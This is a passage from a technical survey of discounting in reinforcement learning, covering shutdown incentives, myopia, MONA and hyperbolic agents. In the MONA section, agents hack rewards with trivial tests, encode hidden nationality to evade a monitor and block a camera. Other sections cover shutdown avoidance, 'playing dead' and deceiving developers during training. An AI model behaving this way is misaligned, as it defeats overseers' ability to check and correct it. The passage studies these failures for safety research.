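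Thorstad also imagines designers replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most goals favor entering it, for any γ below 1. Designers would then have an easy way to make agents harmless. But if a capable agent would recognize that all these states are much alike, the number of states no longer matters, and the argument that most agents avoid shutdown fails along with the argument that they would enter Dreamland.

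If Thorstad is right, there is less reason to accept the drawbacks of a short-sighted agent, and the claim that a lower γ reduces the share of dangerous goals is no longer supported. The simpler argument is unaffected because it doesn't depend on counting goals. An agent that gives the future no weight still loses nothing by its own standard when its operators switch it off.

An agent that accepts shutdown in testing may behave differently once deployed. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study objectives that encourage shutdown, for example because of a high discount rate. Suppose every policy whose value is within ε of the best possible shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps on average,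 provided that it doesn't "play dead". An agent plays dead by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state, so developers have to rule it out separately. The result also doesn't cover the entirely new situations that Krakovna and Kramar consider.

### Short-sighted agents that act for the future

An agent that gives no weight to the future can still act as if it cared about it. *Open Problems in Myopia*, co-written by Hubinger, considers an agent with γ = 0 that imitates a human. Such an agent would never imitate badly now to make its task easier later, for instance by giving the human a simple plan that will be easy to copy. But it can still do harm if it misunderstands the human. If it watches someone buy paperclips and concludes that humans acquire paperclips, it might convert the universe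 into paperclips.

Hubinger tests the idea with a button that gives the agent a reward of 1 in the present episode and −10 in the next. An exponential agent that discounts by episode presses the button if γ is below 0.1, and a hyperbolic one presses it if k is above 9. Hubinger wants agents that reliably press, because refusing means giving up reward now for more later, which deception also requires.

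A clever agent with γ = 0 might still refuse to press. It may notice that the agents in earlier episodes reason just as it does. If all of them press, each gains 1 from its own press and loses 10 from its predecessor's, for a total of −9, and if none press, each gets 0. If the agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its predecessor chose, it does better to refuse, even though it gives no weight to its successor's reward. Philosophers call this reasoning superrationality.

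Uncertainty about the date can have the same effect. Suppose instead that pressing makes every agent after step 1,000 lose 10. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance it is already past that step expects to lose by pressing. Similarly, an AI that can't tell whether it is in training or in use might deceive its developers for a benefit it may be about to receive.

Hubinger suggests looking for a deliberately "dumb" decision theory. An agent that followed it would never cooperate with copies of itself, would always be certain which step it is on, and would never build or become an agent that reasons differently. Causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only what its action causes, comes close but doesn't meet the last condition, since an agent that follows it can gain by changing how it reasons.

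We also can't infer much about an agent's goal from a low γ. An agent could short-sightedly pursue the goal of not pressing the button, and any sequence of actions fits some short-sighted goal. Hubinger considers such goals unlikely in practice because they are more complicated than most reasonable training objectives. A more practical worry is that a network trained with γ = 0 may not reason short-sightedly.

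### Harm after the horizon

A short-sighted agent gives as little weight to later harm as to later power. At a discount rate of 35% an hour, a loss 24 hours away has about 1/31,000 the weight of an immediate one. The paperclip AI would accept the loss of 30,000 paperclips tomorrow to make one more now, and if its reward included harm to people, it would discount that harm in the same way. Developers could confine such an agent to a sealed test, where it can do little lasting damage. In real use, they could subtract the expected later harm from its reward when it acts, but this covers only harms that somebody foresees.

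The agent may also build successors that don't share its discounting. Suppose it writes software and is rewarded when a program passes a test five minutes later. It is then indifferent to what the program does next year, so it has no reason to plan a takeover through it. But a customer may well ask for a program that plans years ahead, and the agent earns its reward by supplying one. Operators could refuse to run any new agent without a separate review. Gunter and colleagues mention a similar safeguard, which counts a shutdown as safe only if the agent has created no remote subagents, though they warn that this may be hard to measure.

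The most common objection is that short-sighted agents would not be very useful. People want flood defenses, medicines and sound investments, which all take a long time to produce benefits, and an agent with a discount rate of 35% an hour would put no effort into any of them. The best reply is that someone else can judge the long-term effects and reward the agent immediately for steps that look promising.

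### Approval in place of patience

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this reply in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training maximizes only the immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. This is equivalent to setting γ = 0. The overseer must base the score on predicted consequences, not on what actually happens.

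If the approval score always equals the value of the best possible future, an agent that looks one step ahead follows the best long-run policy. If the score reflects what an expert would achieve from that point on, the agent does at least as well as the expert. An agent with γ = 0 can therefore carry out long plans, but it relies on the overseer's foresight to do so.

Farquhar and colleagues compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. They looked for multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

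In one setting, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a solution. An unchanging copy of the model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The solution's reward depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. With ordinary training, the agent wrote correct but trivial tests that its solutions could easily pass. It earned a high reward, but its solutions did poorly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the agent earned less reward, but its solutions did better on the separate tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. They had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it, and they believe this affected what it learned in subtle ways.

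In another setting, the agent rewrote synthetic loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based on the rewritten text. The data were biased so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Over five runs, the ordinary agent scored higher than is possible without knowing nationality, yet its monitor penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not change. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without knowing nationality.

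The monitor probably didn't cause the ordinary agent's secrecy. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the agent gained by mentioning nationality, but the agent still hid it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. The experiment shows that training over both steps taught the agent to pass on hidden information, but is weaker evidence that training against a monitor teaches an agent to evade it.

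The remaining setting varied the agent's horizon. In a small grid world, an agent earned 1 for each block it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the task when it detected a block going in, so the agent was meant to push in only one. The agent could score twice by first pushing a block in front of the camera. With accurate approval, an agent with a horizon of one step did the task as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, an agent with some intermediate horizon performed well without blocking the camera. But they had calculated the approval from a policy that already behaved well, and real overseers don't have such a policy.

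A short horizon did not prevent reward hacking when approval depended on outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed model make the decision and used the result as the approval score. The agent again encoded nationality in its tone, and the fixed model detected it. A short horizon also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, for example, the agent could write code that returns the expected answer to each test.

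MONA removes the incentive to influence later rewards, but the agent still gains by influencing the overseer's present judgment. Hubinger gives the example of an agent that plans a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. Reading the propaganda may persuade the overseer, but an overseer who hasn't read it can't judge the novel's effects. If overseers reject whatever they can't judge, the agent can do only work whose benefits are immediate and easy to explain.

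Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version of MONA that looks a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores the agent's own rewards after that. Unlike hyperbolic weights, it gives distant rewards no influence on the present choice. But it uses a moving window, like the one that made Lattimore and Hutter's agent wait forever. Lengthening the window doesn't always help. In one small environment, a one-step agent earns 91 and a two-step agent earns −91.

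The evidence for MONA comes from simple settings, two of which had only two steps. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a series of auctions. They expected two agents to learn to collude under ordinary training but not under MONA. The agents never settled into collusion under either method, so the comparison was inconclusive.

MONA also prevents an agent from learning good plans that its overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game of Go against Lee Sedol. Experts at first took the move for a blunder, so an overseer would have had no reason to approve it in advance. In January 2025, they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct. They made an exception for cases where developers can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch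 them all.

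## Whether hyperbolic agents learn and perform better

Learning agents usually estimate values through the Bellman recursion, which fails for hyperbolic discounting. Researchers have found ways around this, and some report that their agents score higher. In the first large experiment with a deep learning agent, however, little or none of the improvement came from acting on hyperbolic values.

### A hyperbola made of exponentials

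The usual construction averages many exponential discount functions. If γ takes every value from 0 to 1 with equal weight, the average of γ^(kt) is

∫ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1 + kt),

with the integral running from 0 to 1. This follows because γ^(kt+1)/(kt+1), the antiderivative, is 1/(1+kt) at γ = 1 and zero at γ = 0. With k = 1, the average weight is 1/2 at delay 1, 1/3 at delay 2 and 1/4 at delay 3. At long delays the low values of γ contribute almost nothing, so the average depends on values close to 1, and each further step of delay costs less.

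A policy's value is a weighted sum of its rewards, so values average in the same way. Its hyperbolic value is the average of its exponential values at the discount factors γ^k, and an agent can learn each of those with the ordinary recursion. An exact average would need infinitely many values of γ. Fedus and colleagues use a finite set and add up

(γ₂ − γ₁)·V₁ + (γ₃ − γ₂)·V₂ + …,

where V₁ is the value learned with the discount factor γ₁^k, and so on. The spacing matters. With k = 1 and ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 0.9, the sum gives a reward at delay 50 a weight of about 0.0005, when the hyperbolic weight is 0.0196. Fedus and colleagues therefore place more of their values near 1. Other beliefs about the hazard need other mixtures. If the hazard is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and k, for instance, the discount function is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

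The idea predates deep reinforcement learning. Fedus and colleagues credit it to Kurth-Nelson and Redish, who in 2009 modeled animal choice with a set of small agents, each with its own γ, that vote on the next action. The votes closely matched hyperbolic discounting in a standard test that adjusts the delay of a reward. Fedus and colleagues replace the vote with a weighted average and train a single neural network to learn all the values.

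Averaging values over γ gives the exact hyperbolic value only if they all refer to the same policy. Ordinary Q-learning, the method behind the deep Q-network, learns the value of whichever policy is best for the γ in use. On Monday in Miller and Yampolskiy's example, waiting for the reward of 30 is better when γ is above 8/15, and taking the reward of 16 is better when γ is lower. Averaging the best value at each γ gives 10.76, but the hyperbolic value is only 10 for waiting and 8 for taking the 16. An agent that learned this way would therefore overestimate the value of even the better plan.

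### Choosing a path with an unknown hazard

Fedus and colleagues expect hyperbolic discounting to help when the hazard is uncertain and the agent has to choose between small, near rewards and large, distant ones. They built a small environment, Pathworld, with both features. The agent's only decision is which path to take. Path i is i² steps long and gives a reward of i, so path 2 takes four steps and gives a reward of 2. There is no hazard during training. In the test, each episode has its own hidden hazard, drawn from Sozou's exponential prior with a mean of 0.05, and the agent may die before it reaches the reward.

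The true expected reward of path i is therefore i/(1 + 0.05i²). The table lists this value for some of the paths, next to the value an exponential agent would calculate.

| Path | Steps | True expected reward | Value at γ = 0.95 | At γ = 0.975 | At γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 2.07 | 1.89 | 2.39 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.22 | 1.76 | 2.67 | 3.41 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.22 | 1.39 | 2.66 | 3.89 |
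| 7 | 49 | 2.03 | 0.57 | 2.02 | 4.28 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.67 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 3.66 |

Paths 4 and 5 tie for best. With γ = 0.95, which roughly matches the average hazard, the agent takes path 3 and loses about 7% of the best expected reward. With γ = 0.99 it takes path 7 and loses about 9%. With γ = 0.975 it takes path 4 and loses nothing, although it overrates the nearer paths and underrates the farthest.

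Fedus and colleagues scored the agents in Pathworld on how accurately they estimated each path's value. The hyperbolic agent's mean squared error across the paths was 0.002, compared with 0.566 to 2.809 for the exponential agents. Fedus and colleagues acknowledge that the exponential agent with γ = 0.975 picks the right path, but point out that it could choose badly if that path were unavailable. The hyperbolic agent's advantage is thus mostly that its estimates would still be right for a different set of paths.

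The advantage also depends on knowing the distribution of hazards. When the hyperbolic agent used k = 0.1 instead of the correct 0.05, its error rose to 0.493. With k = 0.025 it was 0.814, and with k = 0.2 it was 1.281. Fedus and colleagues still judge the hyperbolic agent more reliable, but the best exponential agent's error, 0.566, was lower than two of these three. When they drew the hazard from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the error was 0.235 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.266 for the exponential agent with γ = 0.975.

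Pathworld can't show whether an agent should reset its weights at every step, since the agent never makes a second decision.

### Where the Atari gains came from

For Atari, Fedus and colleagues built their hyperbolic agent, Hyper-Rainbow, from a version of Rainbow, an agent that adds several improvements to the deep Q-network. One shared network turns the screen into a list of features. For each of several values of γ, a small extra layer uses those features to estimate the value of every action. Hyper-Rainbow combines each action's estimates and takes the action with the highest total. On 19 randomly chosen games, with three runs each, it beat Rainbow in 14, sometimes by a large margin.

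Unlike Rainbow, Hyper-Rainbow learns values for many γs and acts on a hyperbolic average of those values. To separate the effects of these two changes, Fedus and colleagues built Multi-Rainbow, which learns the same set of values but acts on those for a single fixed γ. It did nearly as well as Hyper-Rainbow, and the difference was not significant. They conclude that the gain came from learning over several horizons at once. This serves as an auxiliary task, an extra prediction problem that helps a network learn more useful features.

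Multi-Rainbow's final score was higher than Rainbow's in 39 of the 60 games, lower in 18 and equal in three. Some differences were very large, as in Seaquest, where Multi-Rainbow scored 64,985 and Rainbow 11,792, and Private Eye, where Multi-Rainbow scored 889 and Rainbow 21,591. The auxiliary task also worked badly with prioritized replay, in which the agent trains more often on experiences it predicted poorly. Setting these priorities by averaging the prediction errors over all the γs lowered scores in four of ten games. Early results looked better when Fedus and colleagues used only the error for the largest γ.

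We can learn little about patience from the comparison, because the hyperbolic agent may not have been more patient than the exponential one. For Multi-Rainbow, Fedus and colleagues list k = 0.01 and ten values of γ, none above 0.99. If Hyper-Rainbow used the same settings, its weights fell at least as fast as 0.99^t, because an average of exponentials can't fall more slowly than the slowest of them. Cutting off the exact integral at γ = 0.99 and rescaling the weights to start at 1 gives 0.99^t/(1 + 0.01t). These weights lack the long tail of a hyperbola, and half of their total lies in the first 44 steps, compared with the first 69 for ordinary discounting at γ = 0.99.

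Capping the largest γ keeps learning stable but increases error. In Pathworld, Fedus and colleagues found that lowering the largest γ from 0.999 to 0.99 raised the error from 0.002 to 0.233.

They were not surprised that hyperbolic choices made no difference in Atari. The games are stable and repetitive, and most of the added risk comes from a rule that sometimes repeats the agent's previous action. An agent can learn how dangerous such a game is, so it gains little from a discount function that accounts for unknown dangers.

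### An equation for any discount function

Averaging is unnecessary if the agent's values can depend on the date. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl took this approach in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, which treats time as continuous and assumes that the agent knows how its environment works. Write V(x, t) for the value of being in situation x at time t, and α(t) for the hazard rate that the agent expects at that time. Without random disturbances, their equation is

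α(t) · V = the largest value, over all actions, of R + ∂V/∂t + f · ∂V/∂x,

where R is the rate of reward and f is the speed at which the action changes the situation. The left side is the rate at which the hazard destroys value. The right side adds up what the agent gains from immediate reward, from the passage of time and from moving to a better situation. With a constant hazard the middle term vanishes, and the best action no longer depends on the date.

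Schultheis and colleagues keep the values finite by raising the hyperbolic weights to a power above 1. They also state that values become infinite at a power of 1 or less if rewards have a lower limit, but their proof needs that limit to be positive. If the limit is zero, for example, an agent may never receive any reward, and its value is then zero under every discount function.

To solve the equation, they train a neural network to produce V. They pick situations and times at random and adjust the network to shrink the squared difference between the equation's two sides. The equation can have several solutions, so to reach the right one they start with a very high hazard and gradually lower it. The network then learns short-sighted values before far-sighted ones, much as it does when engineers raise γ during training.

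In one of the two simulated tasks, an agent receives a steady income that it can either spend, for a reward of 0.1 per unit of time, or pay into a bank account. The account earns interest, which also counts as reward. The agent expects a hazard of 3/(1+t) at time t, which falls from 3 at the start. It spends its income at first and later starts paying it into the account, unless the account is already full.

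The agent switches to investing because its expected remaining lifetime grows the longer it survives. At time t, that lifetime is (1+t)/2 units of time. If we ignore the limit on the account and interest stays at 50% per unit of time, each unit invested brings in 0.5 × (1+t)/2, compared with 1 for a unit spent, so investing becomes the better choice after t = 3. An exponential agent with a constant hazard of 3 always has an expected remaining lifetime of only a third of a unit of time, so it never invests.

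The investor switches from the quick reward to the slow one, as it planned from the beginning. Schultheis and colleagues call this a preference reversal, but it is the opposite of what happens to the agent in the Monday and Tuesday example. An agent that reset its weights would always expect to survive for another half a unit. It would spend its income now, plan to start investing three units later, and make the same plan again when that time came.

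In the other task, the agent controls a point on a line, with a modest reward to the right and one up to six times as large at the far left. It collects the modest reward first and heads for the larger one once it expects less risk. Schultheis and colleagues also use the equation in reverse, to infer a discount function from observed choices. The method produces sensible policies in both tasks, but neither task measures whether hyperbolic agents perform better. The method needs a known model of the environment and a finite set of actions, and Schultheis and colleagues expect it to be slow when there are many possible situations.

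### Mixtures that shift with time

Moghimi and colleagues modify the averaging method to account for elapsed time. They object that Fedus and colleagues' agent uses the same mixture at every step, which treats each step as time zero. Its policy is therefore not guaranteed to be best for any single objective. They correct this by multiplying the weight on each γ by γ^t, where t is the number of steps since the start, and rescaling the weights so that the discount for an immediate reward is 1.

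In the Monday and Tuesday example, an agent that keeps the original mixture takes the 16 on Tuesday. The shifted mixture weights each γ in proportion to its value, which raises the average discount for one more day from 1/2 to (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, so the agent waits. An agent that updates on its own survival uses the same weights, and they produce the precommitted policy.

The shift also makes the agent more patient as an episode goes on. Suppose it gives equal weight to γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 at the start. After 50 steps, 99% of the weight is on 0.99, whereas an agent that resets its mixture still weights the two equally.

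Moghimi and colleagues compared the two versions on Atari games, using the same hyperbolic discount function for both. They trained on 50 games for 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual amount, with three runs per game, and left out some especially hard games such as Montezuma's Revenge. The time-consistent agent scored higher in 39 games. Its average improvement was 39.89% and its median 18.14%, so a few large gains raised the average.

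An agent that can see the clock has extra information, which might explain its higher scores. Moghimi and colleagues checked this by also giving the clock to a time-inconsistent agent, and report that their time-consistent agent still did considerably better. The two agents also differ in patience. Late in a long game, the time-consistent agent acts almost like an exponential agent with the largest γ in its set, while the other agent keeps giving weight to much lower values. The higher scores could therefore come from consistency, the longer horizon or both. Testing an exponential agent with that same largest γ would help separate the two explanations, because it would also be consistent.

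This result does not contradict the earlier ablation, in which Fedus and colleagues compared hyperbolic with exponential action choice and found no clear difference. Moghimi and colleagues instead compared two kinds of hyperbolic choice and found that resetting the weights does worse.

### When risk enters the choice

The grid world in which the hyperbolic agent preferred the nearer goal also has agents that dislike risk. Moghimi and colleagues give it six goals, most of which pay one of two equally likely amounts. They measure the value of an uncertain return G as

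−(1/β) · ln(average of e^(−βG)),

where a larger β means more aversion to risk. The table lists the best goal for each kind of agent, with its value in brackets.

| Attitude to risk | Exponential, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70 or 0, at delay 3 (17.92) | 40 or 0, at delay 1 (10.00) |
| β = 0.5 | 40 or 10, at delay 5 (4.65) | 70 or 20, at delay 9 (3.23) |
| β = 1.5 | 20 for certain, at delay 7 (4.19) | 40 or 30, at delay 11 (2.79) |

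Compared with exponential discounting, hyperbolic discounting makes the neutral agent choose an earlier goal and both cautious agents choose a later one. The two nearest goals each carry a 50% chance of nothing. Under this measure, such a gamble is worth at most (ln 2)/β, or 1.39 when β = 0.5, however large the prize. The cautious agents therefore choose among goals at delays of five or more, where each extra step reduces a goal's value less under hyperbolic discounting than under exponential discounting. An observer who saw only which goal an agent chose could easily mistake caution for patience.

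These figures are exact calculations, made without any learning. They show that the shape of the discount function can change a plan in either direction, but not which plan is better.

### Making hyperbolic weights work without an end date

In a task with no end, a hyperbolic agent's values can still be infinite, because the hyperbola's one-step discount factor approaches 1 as the delay grows. Moghimi and colleagues propose capping that factor. With k = 1 and a cap of 0.99, the weights follow the hyperbola up to delay 98 and then fall by 1% per step. The cap makes the values finite, but the agent now discounts the very distant future exponentially.

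They also prove that a cautious agent loses little if it stops accounting for risk after some step T′ and follows an ordinary exponential policy from then on. With the measure of risk above, the loss is at most

β · Δ² · D² / 8,

where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward and D is the sum of all weights from step T′ onwards.

The size of D depends on how the designer sets the cap. In Moghimi and colleagues' algorithm, the cap is the one-step factor at T′. For the plain hyperbola, D then approaches 1/k rather than zero as T′ grows. With k = 1, β = 0.5 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.076 if the switch comes at step 9, 0.064 at step 98 and never below 0.0625. With k = 0.01 and a switch at step 1,000, the bound is about 626, which is uninformative because the agent's total return can't exceed about 340. If the weights are 1/(1+t)² instead, the bound falls from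 about 0.0002 at step 9 to less than 0.000002 at step 98. Moghimi and colleagues assume weights with a finite sum, which excludes the plain hyperbola. A designer who wants to keep the plain hyperbola can fix a cap first and then delay the switch.

The theorem also compares two policies under the same capped weights. It measures what the agent loses by ignoring risk late in its life. The bound does not cover the loss from replacing a hyperbolic tail with an exponential one, which may be the larger loss for a principal who cares about distant harm.

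### Scores and interests

Atari researchers judge an agent by its total score, which is undiscounted. By this standard, the discount function is a training tool, and the best one is whichever leads to the highest score. The agents don't train on the true score either, because the standard setup that Moghimi and colleagues use clips the rewards. A higher score is good evidence that a method helps a network learn to play, but it can't show that someone whose interests extend over decades should want an agent that weights future rewards the same way.

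In another of Moghimi and colleagues' tasks, the choice of weights affects what a person gets. An agent invests a person's savings of 100 over 30 periods. It can buy an early goal after 15 periods for 100, which gives a utility of 1,000, or a late goal at the end for 150, which gives 2,000. It can buy both if the investments do well enough. The table shows results for risk-neutral agents, averaged over three training runs.

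| Discounting | Chance of early goal | Chance of late goal | Average total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.228 | 0.737 | 1,702 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 0.275 | 0.698 | 1,670 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 0.438 | 0.587 | 1,612 |

The hyperbolic agent bought the early goal much more often and produced the lowest total utility. Moghimi and colleagues take this as a sign of human-like impatience that exponential discounting can't capture. But only two dates matter here, so the agent's plan depends only on the ratio between their weights. The hyperbolic agent gives the late date 70% of the weight of the early one, and an exponential agent with a γ of about 0.977 would give it the same weight. The two kinds of discounting differ only when one setting has to cover several horizons. In the 10-period version of the task, the exponential agent would need a γ of about 0.964 to match the hyperbolic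 one.

The hyperbolic agent got about 90 points less total utility than it would have with no discounting, which is a bad result for a client who wants the highest total. But a client who, at the start, valued the late goal at 70% of its stated worth relative to the early one got what they wanted. The experiment takes the weights as given, so it doesn't show which kind of client the agent has.

The Atari results are even weaker evidence about long-run interests, because the games have no consequences that matter after they end. In Fedus and colleagues' setup, an episode lasts at most 27,000 steps, or about half an hour of play. An agent that won by using up something people will need next year would get the same score as one that won without doing so. A test of long-run alignment would have to include losses that people suffer after the agent's rewards have stopped, and count those losses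 separately from the score.

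## How an agent that expects to change its mind would act

The hyperbolic agents that played Atari reset their discount weights at every step without planning for the next reset. An agent that foresees these resets has a harder problem, because it can't count on its later self to carry out today's plan. Lattimore and Hutter treat this as a game whose players are the agent's selves at different time steps, each valuing rewards by its own discount weights.

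In their example, the agent can take a reward of 4 at step 1 and stop. If it continues, it receives 1 and reaches step 2, where it can either take 3 and stop, or take 1 and then receive 3 at step 3. At step 1, the agent weights the rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, it weights the rewards at steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1. These weights don't follow a standard discount function, but they keep the arithmetic short.

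| Choice | Rewards | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Continue, then stop at step 2 | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Continue to step 3 | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

At step 1, the agent would most like to continue to step 3, which it values at 9. But it expects to stop at step 2, because by then it would value stopping at 9 and continuing at 6. From step 1, stopping at step 2 is worth only 5, so the agent stops immediately, which is worth 8. Game theorists call this method backward induction, because the agent solves the last choice first and then works back to the present.

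Both selves would be better off going on to step 3, which would give them 9 and 6 instead of 8 and 0, but the later self can't make a promise that it would keep.

Lattimore and Hutter then lower the reward available at step 2 from 3 to 1. The later self would now go on to step 3, so the agent continues at step 1 and gets the reward of 9. An agent with one fixed list of weights would never do this, because making one result of continuing worse can't give it a reason to continue. An observer who assumes fixed weights could misread what the agent wants.

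### Foresight without commitment

Ordinary hyperbolic weights can have the same effect. Suppose the agent in the Monday and Tuesday example, with k = 1, can also take 9 on Monday if it gives up Tuesday's choice between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday.

| Policy | What the agent does | Reward | Value on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Declines the 9, then takes the 16 on Tuesday | 16 | 8 |
| Equilibrium | Takes the 9 on Monday | 9 | 9 |
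| Precommitted | Waits until Wednesday | 30 | 10 |

The agent with foresight does better than the naive one when judged by Monday's discount weights, but it collects the least total reward of the three agents. It gives in on Monday because it expects that it would otherwise give in on Tuesday. Principals who don't discount would therefore be better off here with the naive agent than with one that has foresight but no way to commit.

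If the 9 is not on offer, the agent would pay up to 2 on Monday to lock in the 30, because it values the plan at 10 and the likely outcome at 8. It could also agree to a fine for taking the 16. Any fine above 1 would be enough, because on Tuesday the agent values the 16 only 1 more than the 30. The agent would then take the 30 and never pay the fine. Miller and Yampolskiy describe a person who similarly promises a roommate $1,000 if the room isn't clean the next day. The commitment has to be hard to undo, because on Tuesday the agent would pay up to 1 to escape it.

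### Which equilibrium

Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium policy exists whenever the agent has finitely many actions and observations and the value still to come shrinks to zero. For a task that ends, backward induction finds one. For an endless task, they set all rewards after some step to zero, find an equilibrium of the shortened task, and repeat with later and later cutoffs. Some sequence of the resulting policies agrees on longer and longer stretches from the start. Its limit is an equilibrium of the endless task because the missing rewards matter less and less as the cutoff moves later.

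An agent that expects to change its mind may have several equilibrium policies. In the environment where the reward for leaving rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on, the naive agent with a two-step window waits forever. With foresight, it has exactly two equilibrium policies, leaving at odd steps or leaving at even steps. It waits if its next self will leave, because the reward will be larger, and leaves now if its next self will wait, because it would otherwise get no reward within its window.

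Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the agent should choose the even-step policy at step 1, since it then collects 2/3 instead of 1/2. But the same reasoning at step 2 favors the odd-step policy, under which the agent waits for 3/4. If every self follows the equilibrium it prefers, the agent never leaves. Lattimore and Hutter consider the problem of choosing between equilibria understudied and count it as another reason to use time-consistent weights.

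Both of these policies depend on the date. An agent that follows the same rule every day may have to randomize. In another example from Miller and Yampolskiy, a person always means to clean the room tomorrow. Suppose cleaning has a utility of −3 on the day and a one-time utility of 16 the day after. With quasi-hyperbolic weights and β = δ = 0.5, cleaning today is worth −3 + 4 = 1, cleaning tomorrow 1.25, and cleaning in two days 0.625.

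"Always clean" is not an equilibrium, because if tomorrow's self is sure to clean, today's self prefers to wait. "Never clean" isn't one either, because cleaning today is better than never cleaning. If every self cleans with probability 2/3, waiting and cleaning are both worth exactly 1, so no self gains by deviating. Cao and Wang (2026) note in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* that an equilibrium without randomization can fail to exist even when the environment has finitely many states. This doesn't contradict the existence theorem, because that theorem allows policies to depend on the date and the history so far.

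### How algorithms find an equilibrium

Policy iteration is a standard way to solve reinforcement learning problems. It starts from any policy, calculates the value of each situation under that policy, switches to the actions that look best given those values, and repeats. For a time-consistent agent, no round can lower the values, so the policy keeps improving. In the cleaning example, the method keeps alternating between always cleaning and never cleaning, because each self should clean if later selves never will and wait if they always will.

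Entropy regularization makes these switches gradual, so a small change in an action's value causes a small change in behavior. It adds a bonus for unpredictable behavior, weighted by λ, to the reward. The agent then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(v/λ), where v is the action's value.

Huang, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* that, with this bonus, policy iteration converges to an equilibrium in tasks with a fixed end. The usual proof fails because the values needn't rise from round to round and nobody knows the equilibrium's value in advance. Huang and colleagues instead show that the differences between successive rounds shrink exponentially. Their theorem allows general discount functions, including hyperbolic ones, but assumes that the agent's actions affect the system's average movement and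 not how random that movement is.

For endless tasks, Cao and Wang prove that a regularized equilibrium exists and that, as λ shrinks to zero, such equilibria lead to an equilibrium of the original task, which may involve randomization. They also prove that policy iteration converges if the agent discounts steeply enough. A smaller λ keeps the problem closer to the original, but guaranteeing convergence then requires steeper discounting. These results don't cover plain hyperbolic discounting with steady rewards, because they require weights with a finite sum and hyperbolic weights don't have one. The convergence theorem also requires a mixture of exponentials in which every γ stays below some limit less than 1, while a hyperbola mixes in values arbitrarily close to 1.

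They also give an example with weak discounting, in which the agent loses 2 at every step it stays in a bad situation and can leave for good by taking an extra penalty of 4. The agent weights a loss t steps ahead by the average of 0.99^t and 0.01^t. If its later selves will probably stay, it puts the future loss at about 51, so every self should leave. If its later selves will almost certainly leave, the future loss is only about 3, which is less than the penalty for leaving now, so every self should stay. With λ = 0.01, policy iteration alternates between these two answers forever, even though the problem has exactly one regularized equilibrium, in which the agent leaves at each step with a probability of just under half.

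A deployed agent often has no exact model of its environment. In *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*, Guo, Huang and Yu (2026) have the agent learn an equilibrium from experience by alternating between two stages. First, the agent holds fixed its estimates of how its present self values what its later selves will do, and uses them to add a correction to the reward. The problem is then an ordinary time-consistent one, and the agent adjusts its actions in whatever direction raises their estimated value. In the second stage, it updates the estimates to fit the new policy. It then repeats both stages.

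In one test by Guo and colleagues, the agent invests to track a market index and discounts the future using an average of two exponentials. After 1,000 training episodes, the learned policy closely matched the known equilibrium. However, they had built much of the solution's mathematical form into the networks, so the agent mainly had to find the right parameter values. They also report that results varied more between runs than with exponential discounting. The test is good evidence that the updates can settle on an equilibrium, though it only weakly suggests that an agent would find one in an unfamiliar task.

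Ko and Huh use Pontryagin's maximum principle from control theory to avoid the broken Bellman recursion, so their agent never has to derive today's values from tomorrow's. They first train a rough policy in a simulator. When the agent has to act, the method simulates many futures from the present situation, restarting the discounting at that moment, and calculates how much a small change in the situation would change the return. The agent then takes the action with the best combination of immediate reward and effect on the situation.

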